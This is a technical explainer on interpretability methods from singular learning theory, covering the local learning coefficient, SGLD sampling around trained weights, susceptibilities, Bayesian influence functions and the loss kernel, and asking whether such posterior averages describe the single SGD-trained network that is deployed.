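# Whether interpretability by posterior sampling describes the trained network that is deployed

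## Trained weights, loss landscapes and Bayesian posteriors

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs. In one family of statistical methods, researchers start from the trained network and randomly draw many slightly different networks, favoring those that fit the data well. They compute averages and correlations over the whole collection and treat the results as facts about the original network, such as how tightly the data constrain its weights or which of its parts respond to computer code. The distribution they draw from is a Bayesian posterior, and much of the theory comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe built for models whose parameters the data cannot fully determine. The network that people use, however, is a single network produced by gradient descent.

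### How training arrives at one setting of the weights

A network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. The full list of weights, written w, may have a few thousand entries or hundreds of billions. Once w is fixed, the function is fixed. A language model takes text x as input and assigns a probability, written p(y | x, w), to every possible next token y (a word or a piece of one).

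Training needs a score for how badly a given w does. The usual one is the average negative log probability of the right answers over n training examples:

L(w) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)

This quantity, the loss, would be zero for a network that gave every correct answer probability one. The loss landscape is a map on which each point is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss at that setting. Training moves the weights downhill.

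The walk is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It begins at random weights. At each step the algorithm picks a random batch of examples, computes the average gradient g(wₜ) of their losses (the direction of steepest increase), and moves a small distance the other way:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η g(wₜ)

where η is the learning rate. The name SGD also covers variants such as Adam, which rescale the step separately for each weight. When the steps run out, the developer keeps the weights that the walk has reached. These are the trained weights, w*.

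Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, describe training as a single map from the starting weights and the random choices made during training to the final weights. The same inputs always produce the same w*, but slightly different inputs may produce a different one. They trained pairs of copies of a network on identical batches after slightly changing one copy. Changing a single weight early in training reliably sent the two copies to different minima, with higher loss on the straight line between them, but the same change later in training did not.

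These differences affect the network's behaviour. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides ten training runs for each of five sizes of small language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differ only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the make-up of the batches. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, apart from two outlying runs, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate, with a Cohen's κ of about 0.5 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the same models' next-token predictions, treating each seed as one draw from a distribution over weights induced by the architecture and training procedure. In the smallest models, predictions differed about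 as much across seeds at the end of training as at the start, although every run had steadily improved. In larger models, predictions slowly converged again.

So w* is one sample from a distribution that the training procedure defines. The posterior is another distribution over the same weights, and the two need not be equal.

### Flat directions in the landscape

Many settings of the weights can have the same or nearly the same loss, and the shape of that set considerably affects the results of sampling.

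If a network has one weight w and its loss is w², the minimum is at zero, and the weights with a loss below a small tolerance c fill an interval of width 2√c. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the minimum is still at zero, but the interval has width 2c^(1/4). When c is 0.0001, the first interval is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2, ten times as wide. The second derivative of w⁴ is zero at the minimum, so the loss has no curvature there. A minimum like this, where the loss is flat to second order in at least one direction, is called degenerate.

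With two weights, flatness can be exact. Consider a network that multiplies its two inputs by u and v and adds the results, and suppose that in the training data both inputs always equal 1 and the right answer is always 0. The squared error is (u + v)². Every point on the line v = −u has zero loss. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, use this loss as their own example: the low-loss region is a strip whose area shrinks like the square root of the tolerance, just as the interval did for a single weight with loss w². The data constrain one combination of the weights and leave the other free. (The exponent in such rules is the local learning coefficient, one of the main quantities that researchers estimate by sampling.)

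The gradient of this loss is the same in u and v, so every SGD step changes both weights by the same amount and u − v stays constant. A run that starts at (0.5, −0.1) ends at (0.3, −0.3). A run from another start ends somewhere else on the line, with the same perfect score, so the random start alone determines the endpoint. The endpoint doesn't affect the output as long as the two inputs are equal, but on a new input of (1, −1) the network returns u − v, which is 0.6 for the first run and could be anything for another.

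Some of the free directions in real networks are generic, as Daniel Murfet, a researcher in singular learning theory, explained to Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. For example, the ReLU, a common type of unit, passes on positive inputs and blocks negative ones, so doubling the weights into it and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. Murfet finds these rescalings rather dull. The more informative free directions differ from one region of the landscape to another, because different solutions to the same task leave different things undetermined. Statisticians call a model regular if different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher information, a matrix that records how fast predictions change in each direction, is positive definite everywhere. All other models are singular. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) point out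 in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that neural networks are singular.

Measurements of curvature broadly fit this picture. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports all the eigenvalues for five small recurrent networks of 4,611 weights each. A few directions account for almost all the curvature, and a count that weights directions by their share of it comes to about 23. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) likewise reports that, in a simplified GPT trained to predict characters in Shakespeare, most eigenvalues lie near zero while the largest is about 217. Directions with near-zero eigenvalues are not exactly flat, though. In the recurrent networks, the eigenvalues decline smoothly over nine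 orders of magnitude with no gap between steep and flat directions, so the number of directions that count as free depends on the chosen cutoff.

### Bayes' rule over weights

A Bayesian statistician faced with the same network and data would not look for a single best w. The procedure starts with a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over weights that ignores the data; a broad Gaussian around zero is a common choice. The likelihood is the probability that the network with weights w assigns to the observed answers. For independent examples it is the product of p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) over the dataset, and since the loss is the average negative log of these factors, the product equals exp(−nL(w)). Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihood to give the posterior:

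p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) exp(−nL(w))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", where the constant of proportionality makes the total probability one. To predict, the statistician averages the predictions of all networks, weighting each by the network's posterior probability.

Samplers in interpretability work mostly use a tempered version with an extra factor β in the exponent:

φ(w) exp(−nβL(w))

The product nβ is the inverse temperature, and it sets how strongly the distribution penalises higher loss. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and two settings of the weights whose losses differ by 0.01. At β = 1, which is Bayes' rule proper, the better setting is e¹⁰ or about 22,000 times as probable, the prior being equal. Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n for their estimates, and the factor drops to about 4. The tempered distribution therefore takes in many networks that the ordinary posterior would all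 but exclude. (Some authors temper the prior as well, so temperatures from different papers do not always mean the same thing.)

The posterior also does not depend on any particular training run. In the example with loss (u + v)² and a prior that gives each weight a standard deviation of 1, the posterior concentrates near the line v = −u and spreads along it as far as the prior allows. Its prediction for the input (1, −1) has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.4. The network that SGD produced returns 0.6 for the same input, and both results follow correctly from their own procedures.

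No formula gives the posterior of a real network in usable form, so researchers have to sample from it. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods generate a chain of weight settings, each produced from the last by a random move, so that in the long run the chain visits each region in proportion to its probability. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran one of the most accurate such methods, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, on a 20-layer image classifier with about 41,000 training images, using up to 512 of Google's TPU chips. Each sample took 70,248 gradient computations over the whole dataset. Three chains, with 720 usable samples in total, took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training over the data. Even then the chains agreed much better in their predictions than in their weights, and for some weights different chains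 were clearly sampling from different distributions. Scaling this up to a modern language model is infeasible. Murfet told Filan that probably nobody will ever model the posterior of very large networks accurately, and he hoped instead to use quantities that are robust to crude sampling.

### Sampling near the trained weights

Cost is one reason to give up on the full posterior. The other is that it answers the wrong question for interpretability. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, say that their concern is with specific networks trained by stochastic optimisers, "rather than ensembles drawn from the full Bayesian posterior", and *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) gives much the same motive. Both follow Lau and colleagues in replacing the prior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The result is the localised posterior:

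p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2) |w − w*|²)

Here |w − w*|² is the squared distance from the trained weights, and γ is the localisation strength. The larger γ is, the closer the samples stay to w*. Ji and colleagues compare the samples to marbles dropped into a valley, which lie higher on average when the valley is steep in more directions.

This change is more significant than it looks, because a prior is supposed to represent what one believes before seeing the data, and this one is centred on weights already trained on those data. The localised posterior is therefore better understood as a probe of the loss landscape around w* than as a rational belief about the weights. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator uses the dataset twice in this way, and report no ill effects in their experiments.

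The theory behind the method also assumes that w* is a local minimum of the loss, which is far from assured for large models. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimates the curvature of the loss for OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters on a standard test text. It finds large negative eigenvalues, which correspond to directions in which the loss curves downwards. This evidence is only indicative, because the training data are not public and a minimum on one body of text need not be a minimum on another. But researchers often choose their own text for sampling, and if the loss on that text decreases away from w*, the samples will also move away, with only the γ term to keep them near w*.

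To draw the samples, most of this work uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, devised to avoid a pass through the whole dataset at every move. For the localised posterior, one update is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (ε/2) nβ g(wₜ) + (ε/2) γ (w* − wₜ) + √ε ξₜ

- wₜ is the current weight setting, and ε is the step size.
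- −(ε/2) nβ g(wₜ) is the loss term. It is an SGD step on a random batch with learning rate εnβ/2.
- (ε/2) γ (w* − wₜ) is the localisation term, which pulls the weights back towards w* in proportion to how far they have strayed.
- √ε ξₜ is the noise term. Each entry of ξₜ is a fresh draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.

Without the noise, the chain would settle at a low point and stay there. The size of the noise has to match the step size ε for the samples to have the right spread. The random choice of batch adds further noise that the formula does not account for. Its variance shrinks with ε², while the variance of the deliberate noise shrinks only with ε, so Welling and Teh reduce the step size towards zero over the run to make the deliberate noise dominate. In practice people tend to keep the step size fixed at a small value. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists 10⁻⁷ for Gemma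 2 9B, a Google language model with nine billion parameters. It is also uncertain whether the chain then samples the intended distribution, because the existing convergence proofs rest on assumptions that degenerate landscapes probably violate, as Hitchcock and Hoogland note in *From Global to Local* (2025).

In the two-weight network at w* = (0.3, −0.3), with nβ at 5,000 and γ at 100, a perfect sampler's first move is pure noise, because the loss gradient and the localisation pull are both zero at w*. From then on, the loss term corrects any movement across the line v = −u but does not affect movement along it. The sampled networks' outputs have a standard deviation of only 0.01 on the training input. On the new input (1, −1), their outputs average 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The average matches the trained network's output because the Gaussian is centred on that network. The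 spread on the new input comes almost wholly from γ, which the researcher chose, and not from the data.

A researcher with such a chain can average any observable, meaning any number computed from a weight setting, such as the loss on one example. Susceptibilities and the other measures in this line of work are all built from these averages. But the chain's starting point, w*, is the only network in it that SGD produced and that will be deployed. This raises the question of when an average over w*'s neighbours is evidence about w* itself.

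## What is computed from the sampled weights

Researchers average the losses of the sampled networks to get the local learning coefficient, one number for the whole neighbourhood of w*. The other measures (susceptibilities, Bayesian influence functions and the loss kernel) are covariances, which show whether two observables tend to rise and fall together from sample to sample. These measures differ only in the choice of observables.

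Most of this work comes from Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory to AI alignment, and from collaborators at the University of Melbourne. In 2026 several Timaeus members, including Murfet, its head of research, joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to found Resolution, a nonprofit first launched as Sequent. Murfet co-wrote the papers that introduced the LLC estimator and susceptibilities. The field is small, and in most cases the people who designed a measure also ran the experiments that support it.

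### The local learning coefficient

Draw a ball around w*, small enough that no point in it has a lower loss than w*. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss is less than ε above L(w*). As ε goes to zero, this volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and it is always a rational number. The multiplicity m is a positive whole number, and when it is 1 the logarithm drops out. The loss u²v² is a case with m = 2. Its low-loss region is a cross that hugs both axes, and inside the square from −1 to 1 the area of the cross is 2√ε (2 + log 1/ε) when ε is below 1, so λ is 1/2.

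Lau and colleagues interpret λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the region when an already small tolerance is halved. For a regular model with d weights, λ is d/2, and degenerate minima have lower values. They therefore treat the LLC as a measure of how complex the trained network is, but only relative to the way its weights encode functions. In their contrived example, a model with a single weight w outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The identity function has an LLC of 1/2, while the far more complicated lookup table has an LLC of 1/16 because the output barely changes with w near w = 0.

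Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead use the average loss of the samples:

λ̂ = nβ (E[L(w)] − L(w*))

Here E is the average over the localised posterior, with β set to 1/log n.

For the one-weight loss L(w) = w^(2k), the calculation can be done by hand. Leave out the localisation, write a for nβ, and let Z(a) be the integral of exp(−a w^(2k)) over all w. The derivative of log Z(a) with respect to a is −E[L]. Substituting w = a^(−1/(2k)) s gives

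Z(a) = a^(−1/(2k)) Z(1)

so log Z(a) is −(1/(2k)) log a plus a constant. Differentiating gives E[L] = 1/(2ka). Since L(w*) is zero, the estimator returns a · 1/(2ka) = 1/(2k), exactly and at every temperature. That is 1/2 for a parabola and 1/4 for a quartic, the same exponents that governed the widths of the low-loss intervals. Localisation disturbs this slightly. For the two-weight network with loss (u + v)², where λ is 1/2, a perfect sampler at nβ = 5,000 and γ = 100 would return 0.4975.

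### The theorem behind the estimator

Real losses are not single powers, so the estimator needs a more general justification. It comes from Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*. His starting point is the free energy F, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model and prior together give to the training data:

F = −log ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw

For large n, F is approximately nL(w₀) + λ log n, where w₀ is the best available setting of the weights and λ is the learning coefficient of the whole weight space. λ could be calculated directly from F, but F is an integral over all the weights, and samplers produce averages instead.

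When n is replaced by tn in the exponent, the derivative of the free energy with respect to t is the average of nL(w) at temperature t, so F is the mean of these averages as t runs from 0 to 1. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) explains that the average must therefore equal F at one temperature. Watanabe proved that this temperature approaches 1/log n as n grows, and that the average of nL(w) at β = 1/log n has the same two leading terms as F. Subtracting nL(w₀) from that average and dividing by log n leaves λ. Lau and colleagues apply this formula around w*.

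The theorem has conditions:

- The number of examples must be large and the temperature must scale with log n.
- The weights must lie in a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded.
- The log probabilities must be analytic functions of the weights (smooth enough to equal their own power series).
- The average log-probability gap between the best weights and any nearby weights must be at least a fixed multiple of the average squared gap. This holds automatically if some setting of the weights reproduces the true data distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say that it is unclear whether it holds for real data.

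The estimate improves slowly as n grows. In the expansion that Lau and colleagues give, the random error relative to λ shrinks like 1/√(λ log n), so halving it by collecting more data requires raising n to the fourth power. This slow improvement matters less for networks with a large λ, because their relative error is already smaller. The localised version also replaces the compact ball with a Gaussian pull. Lau and colleagues conjecture that this change preserves λ for suitable γ, but they have not proved it or worked out which γ are suitable.

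The best evidence for the estimator comes from deep linear networks, which multiply their inputs by several matrices in turn and have no nonlinear units. Mathematicians have worked out the exact learning coefficients for these networks, and the estimates track them in networks of up to 100 million parameters. The exact values aren't known for ordinary networks, so Lau and colleagues only compare estimates with one another. When they trained an image classifier with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum, its estimated learning coefficient was lower and its test accuracy higher.

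### Susceptibilities

The LLC describes the neighbourhood as a whole. Baker and colleagues compute how a posterior average would change if the data changed, to find out which parts of a network respond to which data.

Suppose a fraction h of the training data is replaced with computer code. If L′ is the loss on code, the loss on the mixture is (1 − h)L + hL′, or L + hΔL with ΔL = L′ − L. The posterior average of an observable A is then

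⟨A⟩ₕ = ∫ A exp(−nβ(L + hΔL)) φ dw / ∫ exp(−nβ(L + hΔL)) φ dw

where φ is now the Gaussian centred on w*. Differentiate at h = 0 with the quotient rule. The numerator contributes −nβ⟨A ΔL⟩ and the denominator contributes +nβ⟨A⟩⟨ΔL⟩, which makes

d⟨A⟩ₕ/dh = −nβ (⟨A ΔL⟩ − ⟨A⟩⟨ΔL⟩) = −nβ Cov(A, ΔL)

Baker and colleagues divide by nβ and define the susceptibility as

χ = −Cov(A, ΔL)

Everything on the right-hand side refers to the original posterior. The researcher needs the loss on code for each sampled network, but does not have to train or sample on the new mixture.

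Here is the calculation for five invented samples. The observable A is the extra loss from disturbing the weights of one attention head, a part of a language model that moves information between positions in the text.

| Sample | A | ΔL | Product of deviations from the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 | (−0.01)(−0.02) = 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.48 | (−0.02)(−0.04) = 0.0008 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.56 | (0.01)(0.04) = 0.0004 |
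| 4 | 0.03 | 0.52 | (0)(0) = 0 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.54 | (0.02)(0.02) = 0.0004 |
| Mean | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.00036 |

The covariance is 0.00036 and χ is −0.00036. If nβ is 100, moving 1% of the data to code should change the average of A by 100 × (−0.00036) × 0.01, from 0.03 to 0.02964. Reweighting the five samples by exp(−nβhΔL), as the new posterior would, also gives 0.02964. χ is negative because the samples in which the head is more badly disturbed are mostly those whose loss on code rose more than their overall loss. This suggests that the head helps with code.

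Baker and colleagues use nearly this observable for each head. It is the excess loss from the LLC estimator, L(w) − L(w*), counted only where every weight outside the head keeps its trained value. The susceptibility is therefore roughly the rate at which the head's own learning coefficient changes with the data. This restriction takes a lot of computation because each head requires its own set of samples.

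The new data can also be a single token y after a context x. Baker and colleagues then replace L′ with the loss on that token and subtract each head's average over all tokens. They describe the head as "expressing" the token when the result is negative and "suppressing" it when the result is positive. When the result is positive, disturbances of the head that raise the overall loss tend to make the token more likely.

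### Susceptibility vectors and clusters

A token's susceptibilities for all the heads form a vector, and the vectors for many tokens can be searched for structure. Baker and colleagues did this for a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters and eight heads in each layer, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. The first component accounted for 95% of the variance in one layer and 99% in the other. It had about the same sign and size in every head, and mainly separated the starts of words from their endings.

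They emphasise the second component, which had positive loadings on the five heads of the induction circuit and negative loadings on all the other heads. Earlier work had already identified this circuit in the model. It continues repeated sequences, so if "uv" appeared earlier in the text and "u" appears again, it predicts "v". The same split appeared in all four training runs they examined. This is a success for the method, although the component explained only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, and it helped that the researchers knew which circuit to look for.

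In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million parameters. They computed vectors for 780,000 tokens in context, linked each token to its nearest neighbours, and found 510 clusters with few links to tokens outside them. An opening bracket falls into one cluster when it begins the argument of a function and into another when it labels a multiple-choice option. Different letters share a cluster when they are all variables following a multiplication sign.

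Their explanation is that each susceptibility vector is a weighted sum of the model's responses to patterns in the data. The weights depend only on how strongly each pattern accounts for y following x. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons will therefore have similar vectors, if the model responds to those patterns. Tokens can also be close together because the model doesn't respond to whatever distinguishes them. Nobody can compute the patterns in real text, because this would require the full distribution of every next token, so matching a particular cluster to a particular pattern remains a hypothesis.

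Gordon and colleagues checked the clusters against the features found by sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into recurring parts, and 259 of the 510 clusters had a match. They also recomputed the vectors in larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found that the clusters were still tighter than random groups. When they searched the larger models from scratch, they found only 241 to 358 clusters, perhaps because sampling is harder in those models.

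The autoencoder features came from Pythia-70M, so both checks compare Pythia-14M with other networks. The checks are good evidence that the patterns exist in the training text and that Pythia models in general respond to them, but much weaker evidence about anything specific to Pythia-14M's trained weights.

### Bayesian influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained network would change if one training example counted for slightly more. The classical version assumes that training ends at a minimum of the loss and calculates how the minimum moves. If H is the Hessian of the average loss, so that nH is the Hessian of the loss summed over all examples, the influence of example i on an observable A is

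IF = −∇Aᵀ (nH)⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

where ∇A and ∇ℓᵢ are the gradients at w* of the observable and of the loss on example i. A degenerate minimum makes this formula useless, because H has no inverse. The usual repair is damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity matrix I to nH before inverting it.

The Bayesian version differentiates a posterior average of A with respect to the weight on example i, and the derivation is the same as for susceptibilities:

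BIF = −Cov(ℓᵢ, A)

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* adapts this definition, which contains no Hessian, to single trained networks by taking the covariance over the localised posterior. The paper also shows how the adapted definition relates to the damped classical formula.

Suppose the loss near w* is almost quadratic. Since w* is a minimum, the first-order term vanishes and L(w) is about L(w*) + ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*). Putting this into the localised posterior gives

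p(w) ∝ exp(−½ (w − w*)ᵀ (nβH + γI) (w − w*))

which is a Gaussian with mean w* and covariance matrix (nβH + γI)⁻¹. If ℓᵢ and A are close to linear over the width of this Gaussian, their covariance is the product of their gradients with that matrix in between, and so

BIF ≈ −∇Aᵀ (nβH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

At β = 1 this is the classical influence function, damped by the localisation strength γ. The next correction involves the curvatures of ℓᵢ and A, and when the loss landscape is not quadratic, the covariance also depends on its higher-order features.

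In directions that the data leave free, the size of the influence depends on the researcher's choice of damping, γ, as the two-weight network shows. At w* = (0.3, −0.3), the network returns 0.6 on the input (1, −1). Suppose A is this output, and we add a training example with the same input and a right answer of 0. The example's loss is (u − v)², its gradient is (1.2, −1.2), and the Hessian is zero in that direction, which leaves only γ = 100 in the denominator. The influence is −0.024, but with γ = 1,000 it would be −0.0024. The undamped formula gives no value, and it shouldn't, because any positive weight on the new example, however small, makes the minimum jump to (0, 0), where the output is 0.

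In Pythia-2.8B, some of the strongest correlations between tokens link "She" with the French "elle", and "3" with "three". For an image classifier, the Bayesian influence function often selects the same or similar training images as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classical influence function. This agreement is some evidence that the sampling works. But the two methods should agree wherever the loss landscape is close to quadratic, so their agreement can't show that the higher-order terms add anything. Retraining without some of the data is a more demanding test.

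### The loss kernel

If A is itself the loss on some example, the Bayesian influence function is minus the covariance of two losses. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, drop the minus sign and allow any pair of inputs z and z′, including ones that the network never saw in training:

K(z, z′) = Cov(ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w))

Researchers usually divide each covariance by the two standard deviations to get a correlation between −1 and 1. A high value means the same small changes to the weights improve or worsen the network's performance on both inputs. Researchers take this as evidence that the network handles the two inputs in similar ways.

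Adam and colleagues also prove that if two tasks depend on separate sets of weights, the covariance between inputs from different tasks is exactly zero, because the total loss is a sum of two independent parts and the Gaussian around w* splits in the same way. To test this, they trained a small transformer to do both addition and division modulo 97. Covariances across the two tasks clustered tightly around zero, while those within a task were much larger. However, the tasks used separate input vocabularies, which already encouraged the network to keep them apart, and the researchers did not know whether it really used separate mechanisms.

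Two computations can share weights even when their kernel entry is zero. In the two-weight network, the loss on the input (1, 1) depends on u + v and the loss on (1, −1) depends on u − v. These two combinations vary independently under the localised posterior, so the kernel entry for the pair is zero even though both computations use both weights. Adam and colleagues accept that real mechanisms may separate only after a change of coordinates.

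They then computed the kernel for the image classifier Inception-v1 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, which took three hours on four A100 GPUs. Photographs of related things tended to have correlated losses. The correlations separated animals from objects and dogs from birds, in broad agreement with WordNet, a hand-built hierarchy of word meanings. The kernel had no coherent structure before training, so the network learned this hierarchy. Adam and colleagues nonetheless describe what the kernel reveals as "functional correlation, not causation", and recommend using it to generate hypotheses that researchers can test by intervening on the network.

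## Four meanings of the claim that samples describe the network

The claim that posterior samples describe a trained network can mean at least four things. Each meaning supports different conclusions, and different evidence would refute it.

| Claim | What it would license | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Typical draw: w* is a typical draw from the global posterior | Predicting from the posterior which of several solutions training will probably find | Many training runs whose endpoints have a different distribution from posterior draws |
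| SGD as sampler: near the end of training, SGD moves as a posterior sampler would | Treating late checkpoints as samples, and predicting further training from posterior responses | SGD weights that spread in other directions, or by other amounts, than the posterior prescribes |
| Probe: the localised posterior measures the loss surface around w*, whatever process produced w* | Statements about how the loss and other observables vary near w* | For a given measurement, draws that stray too far from w*, or chains that disagree with each other or with known answers |
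| Mechanism: posterior averages reveal how w* computes its outputs | Naming the parts of the network that carry out a computation | Interventions on w* that contradict the naming, or different mechanisms that give the same measurements |

### How the claims depend on one another

The typical-draw claim can be true when the SGD-as-sampler claim is false. An example is the two-weight network with loss (u + v)², when its starting weights are drawn from a prior that gives each a standard deviation of 1. SGD never changes u − v, so over many runs the final output on the input (1, −1) varies exactly as much as it does under the posterior. With enough data, the distribution of SGD's endpoints coincides with the posterior. But SGD does not move along the line v = −u, as a posterior sampler does. The match also depends on the starting weights. If their standard deviation were 0.1, the endpoints would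 be a tenth as spread out as the posterior.

Even a typical draw can differ a lot from the posterior average, so the typical-draw claim justifies using the average to describe the trained network only when the observable varies little across the posterior.

The reverse case needs a loss with two minima. Consider a network with a single weight w that outputs

f(x) = (w + 1)(w − 1)² x

and suppose that the right answer is always 0. If the inputs have a mean square of 1, the average squared error is

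L(w) = (w + 1)² (w − 1)⁴

The loss is zero at w = −1 and w = +1, and peaks at about 1.4 at w = −1/3. SGD with small steps ends at −1 if it starts to the left of the peak and at +1 if it starts to the right. If the starting weight is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 37% of runs end at −1. If the same Gaussian is the prior and nβ is 10,000, only about 3% of the posterior lies near −1.

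Suppose SGD jittered around each minimum exactly as a posterior sampler would. It would still never cross the peak, where the posterior density is lower by a factor of about e^14,000, and 37% of runs would still end at −1. The typical-draw claim would therefore be false even though the SGD-as-sampler claim was true.

The probe claim depends on neither of them. The formula for the localised posterior contains w*, the loss, nβ and γ, but no term for how w* was found. Samples drawn near −1 therefore measure the loss surface near −1, even if someone set that weight by hand. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) uses susceptibilities in this way, and its theorems apply to any machine that gives the right answers, however it was found.

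The probe claim does need draws that stay close enough to w* and a sampler that works, and neither is guaranteed. Ji and colleagues report that in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, standard settings let the draws move each weight by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions. When they made the pull toward w* strong enough to prevent this, they were sampling only the Gaussian around w*, with almost no information from the loss. *Patterning in Practice* also acknowledges that the relationship between its samples and the intended posterior is "not under good theoretical control".

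A further problem is that w* may not be a minimum of the loss. Ji and colleagues avoid this by replacing the loss with the divergence between the trained network's predictions and the perturbed network's. That divergence is never negative and is zero at w*, so w* is a minimum by construction. However, the surface no longer measures how well the network fits the data.

The mechanism claim needs the probe claim and a further premise connecting the loss surface to the network's computation. Evidence about SGD cannot supply that premise. Even if SGD sampled the posterior perfectly, we would know only that the samples are networks training might have produced, not how any of them works. Gordon and colleagues are fairly modest about the existing evidence, saying that earlier work established the use of susceptibilities to study internal structure "in very small language models".

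### Two minima with one function

The one-weight network outputs zero for every input at both minima, so no test of its behaviour could tell them apart, but their learning coefficients (λ) differ. Near w = −1, the factor (w − 1)² is about 4, so the loss is about 16(w + 1)², a parabola, and λ is 1/2. Near w = +1, the factor w + 1 is about 2, so the loss is about 4(w − 1)⁴ and λ is 1/4. The interval where the loss is below 0.0001 is about 0.005 wide around −1 and 0.14 wide around +1, which is why the posterior puts much more probability near +1. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives another example, with two loss functions that are zero at the same places but have different learning coefficients.

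The LLC therefore describes how the function changes when the weights change, as well as behaviour, and this depends on the networks around w* as well as on w* itself. If the designer had written (w − 1) instead of (w − 1)², the network at w = +1 would still output zero for every input, but its λ would be 1/2. The LLC would not identify which factor vanishes at each minimum, though one could say that the two minima use different mechanisms because these factors differ. A different parametrisation could also give both minima the same LLC.

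Something similar happens in trained networks. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to steer a mouse to cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. Late in training, several measures of complexity kept falling together even though the mouse's choices of move had almost stopped changing. The researchers interpret this as continuing internal reorganisation. They also changed the network's internal activity directly to push the mouse away from particular directions. On average, this was harder for the directions they had identified using susceptibilities. This result is better evidence about mechanism than the falling complexity, which would also occur if the weights drifted to a flatter region without changing the computation.

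### From local geometry to internal structure

Why average over samples at all, when the loss at w* is easy to compute? In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet answer this for a reward model, a network that scores responses and is used to train other models. Theirs prefers long and heavily formatted responses. On a benchmark of paired responses it picks the better one 87.6% of the time when the better one also has the fancier style, but only 42.4% of the time when the worse one does. Instead of the gap in losses at w*, they use the average gap over the localised posterior. Their argument has four premises:

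1. Bias is a matter of how the model computes its reward.
2. How a model computes shows up in the local geometry of the loss, meaning the way the loss changes as the weights vary around w*.
3. Posterior averages are sensitive to this geometry.
4. Posterior averages have derivatives with respect to the training data, so researchers can work out which examples to reweight.

The first premise is reasonable if the aim is to predict behaviour on new inputs, because two models can have the same accuracy gap for different reasons and so behave differently on other inputs. But the two accuracies already establish that this model is biased, and they are measured on w* without any sampling. Averaging over samples can help only to explain why the model is biased.

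#### Does the computation show up in the geometry?

The mechanism claim rests mainly on the premise that the local geometry encodes internal structure, which Elliott and Murfet (2026) "take for granted" in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, a primer on the theory. Snikkers and colleagues prove some cases of it for Turing machines, abstract computers that follow a table of instructions. They let the machine misread each entry in the table with some probability. These probabilities act as continuous weights, and the loss is zero for any machine that always gives the right answer.

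In their main example, the machine has to accept strings that contain an A or a 0. Some machines send accepted and rejected strings through separate intermediate states, while in others the two kinds of string share states. The researchers prove that separation forces two blocks of the susceptibility matrix to have rank at most 2, meaning that all the rows of a block are combinations of two patterns. They then estimated susceptibilities for 38,019 simple machines that all gave the same answers on the test strings. The low ranks appeared in exactly the machines that keep the strings separate, so susceptibilities distinguished mechanisms that the tests could not. It helped that each weight in this setting is defined as the error rate of one line of a known program, whereas a neural network's weights have no predefined meaning.

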